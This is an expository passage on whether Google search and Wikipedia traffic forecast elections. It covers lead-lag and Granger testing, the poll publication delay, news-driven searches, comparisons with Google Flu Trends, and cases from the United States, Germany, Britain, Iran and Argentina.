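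Researchers can choose the data window, the filter and the definition of success after seeing the election result, just as they can with search terms. This can bias even honest work, because someone who knows the result will find the choices that lead to it more sensible.

Forecasts published before the vote are much harder to adjust to fit the result. The New Zealand team submitted its cannabis forecast before the count, and Askitas put his numbers for Greece and Britain on record. His British reading is especially valuable because no one can quietly drop it now that "leave" has won.

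Before the 2016 election, Gabriel and Stephens-Davidowitz also published forecasts of turnout rather than vote shares. They thought Black turnout might be lower, because people in cities with large Black populations were searching less for voting information than in 2008 and 2012. Black turnout did fall. They also doubted that white voters without a college degree would turn out in unusually large numbers, because searches for voting information had not risen in less educated cities. Many analysts later credited these voters with Trump's victory.

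A public forecast is most useful if the forecaster also names a baseline and states what would count as a failure. The forecast "Trump will get 52% of the two-party vote, and our error will be smaller than that of the final polling average" can be proved wrong, unlike "Trump will do well," which fits almost any result.

### When polls are poor

Supporters of search data can reply that beating a good German pollster is too hard a test. Searches may be more useful where polls are rare, outdated or unreliable. In Iran in 2013 and Greece in 2015, search data came closer to the election results than the polls that researchers cite. The German researchers add that search data are free, so larger errors may be acceptable when a rough estimate is enough.

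Adding search data to polls can modestly improve a forecast, mainly where the polls are inaccurate. Suppose a search forecast has a typical error of 15 points, as in Erokhin's regression, and that its errors are unbiased and unrelated to those of the polls. If polls typically miss by 3 points, the best combination gives searches a weight of about 4% and reduces the error only to 2.9 points. If polls typically miss by 8 points, the weight rises to about 22% and the error falls to 7.1 points.

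Conditions that make polls unreliable can also make search data unreliable. When Turkey held a referendum in 2017, only about 54% of people there used the internet, and some opponents of the government's proposal lost their jobs or faced prosecution. Researchers who studied the referendum suspect that many people were afraid to express their views, which would help explain why polls put "yes" anywhere from 44% to 61%. Fear of surveillance might also explain why so few people searched for "no". Both the polls and the search data would have been unreliable for forecasting, possibly with errors in the same direction.

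Bad polls are also easy to identify after an election. Iran and Greece look like good places to use search data because the polls there turned out to be wrong. A fair test would choose countries before the vote, such as those with few pollsters or large past polling errors, and report the results for all of them.

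## Whether searches run ahead of polls and news or follow them

Google publishes search data within minutes, while polls take days, so a rise in searches may look like early evidence of a rise in support. That inference involves three claims, and each needs different evidence.

To test the claim that searches move before polls do, a researcher needs daily figures for both and the dates of the poll interviews. To test the claim that searches improve a forecast that already uses polls, a researcher needs to compare the same forecast's errors with and without search data over several elections. The best evidence for the claim that searches reveal preferences and don't just react to news coverage would be records of what individual people searched for and how they voted. Without such records, researchers can at least check whether searches still predict support after accounting for the amount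 of news about each candidate.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. Suppose that support for a candidate typically drifts by 0.3 points a day, that the last polls interview people two days before the vote, and that polls typically miss by 3 points for other reasons. Searches that perfectly revealed those last two days of drift would reduce the typical error only from 3.03 points to 3. Searches that move exactly when opinion does could still improve a forecast by canceling some of the polls' random errors. Searches that people make only because of the news could also predict votes if the same news leads people to vote for the candidate.

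### How to test for a lead

The simplest test is to correlate polls with earlier and later searches. Let P_t be a candidate's share in the polls on day t, and S_t the candidate's search share. The researcher correlates P_t with S_(t−L) for many lags L. If the correlation is highest at L = 5, searches seem to lead polls by five days, and if it is highest at L = −5, they seem to follow by five days.

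Two series that both rise during a campaign will correlate at almost any lag, even if they are unrelated. Researchers can reduce this problem by correlating day-to-day changes instead of levels. If they try many lags, one may also fit by chance, as can happen when they try many search terms.

A better test takes into account that today's poll usually resembles yesterday's:

P_t = a + b·P_(t−1) + c·S_(t−1) + error

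If c is clearly different from zero, yesterday's searches help predict today's poll even when the researcher knows yesterday's poll. With b = 0.9 and c = 0.04, a 5-point rise in search share raises the next day's predicted poll by 0.2 points. If the share stays 5 points higher, the predicted poll eventually rises by 2 points in total.

This is a Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger. Researchers usually include several earlier days and also run the test in the other direction, to see whether polls predict searches. *Predicting Financial Markets* (2011) shows why the second direction matters. A survey of investor sentiment didn't help predict the VIX, a measure of expected swings in the stock market, but the VIX did help predict the survey.

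The same paper warns that a Granger test finds "merely a statistical pattern of lagged correlation" and doesn't establish causes. If people search for a debate's start time, and the debate then changes their minds, the searches will predict the change without causing it. A significant result also doesn't prove that searches move first. Yesterday's poll is an imperfect measure of yesterday's opinion, so searches may improve the prediction only by correcting the poll's sampling error. Averaging several recent polls makes this less likely.

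To find out whether searches contain more than the news does, the researcher adds the candidate's share of news coverage, N:

P_t = a + b·P_(t−1) + c·S_(t−1) + d·N_(t−1) + error

If c falls to about zero, the amount of news was just as informative as the searches. If c stays the same, searches contain information that the amount of news doesn't, but that information isn't necessarily about preference. A count of news stories doesn't distinguish a flattering interview from a scandal, so searches might just reflect how interesting the stories were.

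Finally, the researcher should test the equations on data not used to fit them, because adding any variable improves the fit to old data. For example, they could fit the equations with and without S to the first 100 days of a campaign, predict day 101, add that day to the data, and predict day 102. If searches help, the version with S will have the smaller mean absolute error. To test forecasts of votes rather than of the next poll, the researcher has to use whole elections instead of days.

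Medeiros and Pires (2021) warn in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models* that a single download can make search data look useful by chance. An improvement in forecasts is more convincing if it appears in most of a set of separate downloads.

### How a debate creates a false lead

Suppose candidate A wins a debate on the evening of day 0. A's support rises from 45% to 49% that evening, and A's search share rises too. A pollster interviews people on days 1 to 4 and publishes the result on day 6. On a chart that shows polls by publication date, searches rise six days before the polls, even though searches and opinion rose at the same time.

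The lead looks more gradual if the pollster starts a new four-day poll every day:

| Publication | Interviews | Interview days after the debate | A's support in the poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | Days −3 to 0 | 0 of 4 | 45% |
| Day 3 | Days −2 to 1 | 1 of 4 | 46% |
| Day 4 | Days −1 to 2 | 2 of 4 | 47% |
| Day 5 | Days 0 to 3 | 3 of 4 | 48% |
| Day 6 | Days 1 to 4 | 4 of 4 | 49% |

A Granger test would find that searches help predict these polls. If A's search share stays high all week, it is high on each day from day 2 to day 5, and the poll rises by a point the day after each of them. The regression therefore gives searches a positive coefficient.

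Dating the day 6 poll by the middle of its interviews reduces the searches' apparent lead over the polls to two and a half days. Some researchers instead assign a poll's result to every day on which the pollster interviewed people. This removes the publication delay but can date a change in the polls too early. The poll with interviews from day −2 to day 1 raises A's average on day −2, so the polls seem to move two days before the debate. The best solution is to use separate results for each day of interviews, but pollsters seldom publish them.

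The six days may still help someone who wants to know what voters think now. But this advantage comes from the time polling takes, and it disappears once a pollster publishes interviews from after the debate.

### Comparing searches with polls day by day

Few researchers have directly tested whether searches lead polls. More often, researchers show that the two move together. In Canada's 2015 campaign, the Maclean's article *Can Google predict who will win the election?* put charts of searches and poll averages side by side. Both showed Justin Trudeau pulling away from Stephen Harper while Tom Mulcair fell behind, but this similarity doesn't establish whether searches or polls moved first.

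Westwood's *How to Measure Public Opinion in the Networked Age* compared searches for "Obama" and "McCain" with 436 polls from August 1 to November 2, 2008. Westwood spread each poll over its interview days and calculated Obama's daily lead in the polls and in searches. The correlation between the two leads was 0.61. McCain overtook Obama in searches only around the Republican convention, when he also briefly led in the polls.

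Westwood reports that the correlation is highly significant, but the usual significance test assumes that the days are independent. Polls and searches both change slowly, so 94 days contain much less information than 94 independent observations. If, for example, each series had a correlation of 0.9 with its own value the day before, the 94 days would contain about as much information as 10 independent ones. A correlation would then have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level.

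Obama's leads in searches and in polls also sometimes moved in opposite directions. Between October 21 and October 30, the day after he broadcast a long television advertisement, his search lead tripled while his poll lead fell from 7.6 to 6.4 points. Westwood compared only same-day figures, so his results can't show whether searches change before polls do.

Polls are also difficult to predict from anything except earlier polls. *Analyzing Mass Media influence using natural language processing and time series analysis* (2019) finds that the gap between Clinton and Trump in the 2016 polls was essentially a random walk, so its past changes don't help predict the next one. The best simple forecast of tomorrow's gap is therefore today's gap. The paper tests news topics rather than searches, but a forecast that adds search data has to beat the same baseline.

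The study that comes closest to a full test covers the 2016 Republican primary. Its researchers collected daily data from June 2015 to January 2016 on eight candidates' search shares, support in about 200 national polls, and shares of mentions on CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Their model let each of the three series affect the other two and accounted separately for seven debates. However, they treated the direct relationship between searches and polls as outside the study's scope and concentrated on the news.

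Their poll data would also have made it hard to detect searches running slightly ahead of polls. They estimated support on each day by fitting a smooth line through polls from about ten days before to ten days after that day. With a simple 21-day average, a candidate whose support suddenly jumped by 6 points would seem to have gained 1.7 points five days before the jump. The researchers reduced this problem by giving more weight to polls closer to each day, and their results hardly changed when they dated the polls differently, but the smoothing still mixes later opinion into earlier days.

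### Searches after news coverage

The evidence that searches follow the news is much stronger. For all eight Republicans, an increase in television coverage led to a significant increase in search share. For Trump, the effect of a one-point increase in coverage lasted three days. The researchers found little evidence that higher search shares led to more coverage. Trump was the only candidate whose support in the polls rose significantly after an increase in coverage.

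For seven of the eight candidates, more coverage reliably brought more searches but no detectable gain in support. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a jump in searches as a jump in preference.

The communication researchers Weeks and Southwell also found that searches followed news coverage when they studied the false rumor that Barack Obama was secretly a Muslim. According to The Lantern, Ohio State University's student newspaper, they compared daily Google searches about the rumor with coverage of it on seven television networks and in about 30 newspapers from June 1 to November 4, 2008. Ohio State University reported that searches rose significantly on days with more television coverage, declined the next day, and had no association with that coverage by the fourth day. People who searched for the rumor may have believed it, doubted it or never heard it before, so the study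 measures curiosity rather than support.

Joseph Ripberger, who later studied Senate races with Swearingen, found in 2011 that searches correlate with media coverage, although the correlation alone doesn't show which comes first. *Media agenda setting and online search traffic* (2010) examines breaking stories, which people can't search for before they happen, and treats the volume of coverage as an influence on searches.

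Events that people expect are harder to interpret. Diaz, Gamon and colleagues (2016), in *Online and Social Media Data As an Imperfect Continuous Panel Survey*, compared news, searches and tweets about Obama and Mitt Romney during the 2012 campaign. The amount of news one day helped predict the amount of Twitter discussion the next, but Twitter discussion didn't help predict the next day's news. They don't report this test for searches. News coverage built up slowly before major events, while searches and tweets jumped when the events took place. A newspaper's preview of a debate will therefore seem to cause the next day's tweets, even if people are only reacting to the debate.

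Diaz and colleagues also had information on the people who searched, which Google Trends doesn't provide. The research company ComScore recorded the searches of 267,518 panel members and knew their age, gender and income. Men made 55% of the searches for the candidates on an average day but only 33% on the last day of the Democratic convention. If 50% of men's searches and 60% of women's were for one candidate, the drop in men's share of searches would by itself raise that candidate's search share from 54.5% to 56.7%. A forecaster could mistake this for a gain in support, although nobody had changed their mind. If a panel like this also recorded how its members voted, researchers could test whether searches reveal preferences.

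The effect of news on searches may also differ between countries. *The Google voter* (Trevisan, Hoskins and colleagues, 2016) linked Google searches to major news events in British and American campaigns. In the United States, spikes in searches suggested that even a seemingly trivial event could lead voters to look up related policy issues. The researchers did not find this in Britain. A lag or effect estimated in one country may therefore not apply in another.

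Searches can follow polls when the polls themselves make news. According to The Drum's *Polls are often wrong* (2024), Labour was the most searched British party on nearly every day of the month before the 2024 election. Reform UK overtook Labour when Nigel Farage announced that he would stand, when Reform launched its manifesto, and when a story about Reform's strong polling broke in mid-June.

Voters may also use polls to decide whom to look up. The political scientists Utych and Kam studied how a candidate's chances affect this decision. Salem and Stephany draw on this work to argue that voters are unlikely to spend time on challengers who can't win. If a good poll convinces people that a candidate has a chance, more will search for that candidate, and some may then vote for them. Searches would then follow one poll and precede the next.

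### Rick Perry and Newt Gingrich

Google's *Digital Horserace* (2011) and two earlier posts on the company's politics blog follow the race for the 2012 Republican nomination. On August 11, 2011, Google reported that Texas governor Rick Perry was the most searched Republican in the country, although he hadn't entered the race. He announced his candidacy two days later and led national polls by the end of the month.

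Journalists had been discussing Perry's plans for weeks, so the searches that seemed to run ahead may have followed news coverage. In September, he still led in searches, and Google explained that people were looking him up as they "hear, read, and talk about him." He never won a primary and withdrew in January.

Google also had some successes. Before Iowa's straw poll in August, Michele Bachmann and Ron Paul were the most searched of the announced candidates in the state, and they finished first and second. In a special election for a New York congressional seat, Bob Turner pulled ahead of David Weprin in searches in the last few days and won. But in September, Google used searches to argue that Bachmann might still be a serious contender, contrary to media reports. She finished sixth in the Iowa caucuses and dropped out the next day.

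In December, Google found that searches for Newt Gingrich had risen sharply after a debate on November 9. By then he led Romney in recent searches in all four early states. The table compares these search leads with the polls Google described at the time and with the eventual winners.

| State | Ahead in searches | Ahead in polls | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Gingrich | Gingrich | Santorum |
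| New Hampshire | Gingrich | Romney | Romney |
| South Carolina | Gingrich | Gingrich | Gingrich |
| Florida | Gingrich | Gingrich | Romney |

New Hampshire was the only state where searches and polls disagreed, and the polls were right. Romney won with 39% of the vote, and Gingrich got 9%. One state is weak evidence, but such disagreements matter to a forecaster who already has polls.

### Whether searches improve a forecast that uses polls

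In earlier research, search shares predicted success in presidential primaries even after Swearingen and his colleagues controlled for polls, and the order of the candidates' names in searches was related to polling errors in 2012. But in Germany's 2021 election, forecasts that combined searches with polls beat the latest poll in only about a quarter of the data windows.

Wikipedia traffic also provides some evidence. Yasseri and Bright (2015), in *Wikipedia traffic data and electoral prediction*, studied 59 party results in the European Parliament elections of 2009 and 2014. Their baseline model used each party's share of newspaper mentions, whether the party was new, and whether it was in government. They then added each party's share of Wikipedia page views in the week before the vote. The table shows how much of the variation between parties each model explained.

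| | Without page views | With page views |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 75% | 76% |
| Change in vote share since the last election | 5% | 32% |

Page views were almost useless for predicting how big a party was but helped predict whether it was growing. This makes sense if people mostly look up parties when they are thinking of switching. However, the baseline doesn't include polls, which also measure change, and the researchers didn't test the model on other elections.

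Yasseri and Bright found little correlation between a party's newspaper mentions and its page views. This does not necessarily contradict the American evidence, because Yasseri and Bright compared different parties in the same week, while the American researchers followed the same candidates or the same rumor from day to day. A new party's page views can rise whenever it is in the news, even if it gets far less coverage than the governing party.

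Smith and Gustafson came closer to the right test in 2017. According to Salem and Stephany, they combined page views with polls for fewer than 200 Senate candidates between 2008 and 2012 to see whether page views explained differences in results that polls didn't. They did not find that page views could predict elections on their own.

More recent work hasn't settled the question. Erokhin compared searches in 2024 with election results but not with polls. *Searching for Change* (2025), a preprint on Argentina's 2023 presidential election, relates daily searches for the candidates to the economy and doesn't compare those searches with polls either.

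### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends faced the same problem with much better data. Google compared about 50 million common queries with past figures for doctor visits due to flu-like illness, and kept the 45 that together matched them best. The project's first paper reported that the estimates were 97% accurate. They were available up to ten days before the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

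This lead was similar to the one in the debate example. People searched when they or their relatives felt ill, while the CDC needed time to collect reports from doctors. Google's data could therefore show illness earlier than the CDC's without predicting infections.

Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic. From 2011 to 2013 it consistently overestimated flu, and at one point its estimate of doctor visits was twice the CDC's figure. In the fall of 2013, Google started correcting for searches caused by flu news.

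In 2022, Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared all of Google Flu Trends' estimates from March 2007 to August 2015 with a simple rule of repeating the most recent official figure. The mean absolute error was 0.38 percentage points for Google Flu Trends and 0.20 for the simple rule. Google's estimates were newer than the official figures but less accurate than assuming nothing had changed.

Search data could still help correct the official figures. Lazer and colleagues found in 2014 that regularly recalibrating Google Flu Trends and combining it with slightly old CDC data worked substantially better than using either source alone. Djorno and colleagues' more recent flu forecasts also combined search data with official figures.

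An election forecaster can repeat the latest poll average as a baseline, but can't recalibrate the way flu researchers do. Flu researchers get a new official figure every week, so they soon notice when people start searching differently. Votes are counted only once, at the end, so until then the forecaster can only compare searches with polls. If the polls overstate a candidate by 4 points, a method continually adjusted to match them will have the same error.

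Flu researchers also have far more results to learn from than election forecasters do. The comparison by Katsikopoulos and colleagues covers more than 400 weekly results, while American presidential elections produce one result every four years.

### Sudden entrants, primaries and places with few polls

Searches should be most useful when support changes faster than pollsters can measure it. Hassan Rouhani was an outsider in Iran's 2013 election until about a month before the vote, and Yasseri and Bright found that his late rise showed up in both Google searches and Wikipedia page views.

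However, people also look up new candidates and parties because they don't know them. In the European elections, an established party gained about 4 points of the vote for every 10 points of additional Wikipedia share, but a new party gained only about 1.5. Reform UK was second in searches before the 2024 British election and finished third in votes, well behind the Conservatives. A forecaster who noticed its rise in searches would have been right that its support was growing but could easily have overestimated by how much.

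Argentina's Javier Milei also rose quickly. *Searching for Change* finds that searches for the candidates increased with the price of dollars on the informal market and with official inflation. Economic trouble may have made voters look for alternatives, but it could also have made them follow news about every candidate more closely.

Presidential primaries are promising for predicting results from searches because voters can't choose by party and many decide late. HuffPost suggested that searches might help explain who wins, because endorsements from party leaders are a poor guide when the leaders can't agree. Fortune (2016) reported that searches for John Kasich spiked on the day of the 2016 New Hampshire primary, in which he finished second. But a spike on the day of the vote leaves a forecaster almost no time to use it, and some of the searchers may already have heard about the results.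 Searches for Jeb Bush also spiked that month, because he had dropped out.

Low search numbers can be just as misleading. A study of the 2016 Republican primary had to leave out Kasich because at times so few people searched for him that Google provided no data. Yet he stayed in the race longer than any other candidate except Trump.

Sometimes there is no vote to show whether the searches or the polls were right. According to 720 Strategies' *Is Google Trends Better Than Polling?*, Kamala Harris was fifth in the national Democratic polls in November 2019 but seventh in searches, behind Andrew Yang and Tulsi Gabbard. She withdrew in early December, before anyone had voted.

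Even a rough measure could improve a forecast in places with few polls, but those are also the places where it is hardest to check whether searches lead opinion, because the check requires frequent polls. A compromise is to study countries that have good polls but ban the publication of new ones shortly before a vote, as Italy does for the last 15 days. On the eve of each Italian election, a forecaster could publish the last legal poll average and a version adjusted for changes in search shares since then. A few elections would show which had the smaller errors.
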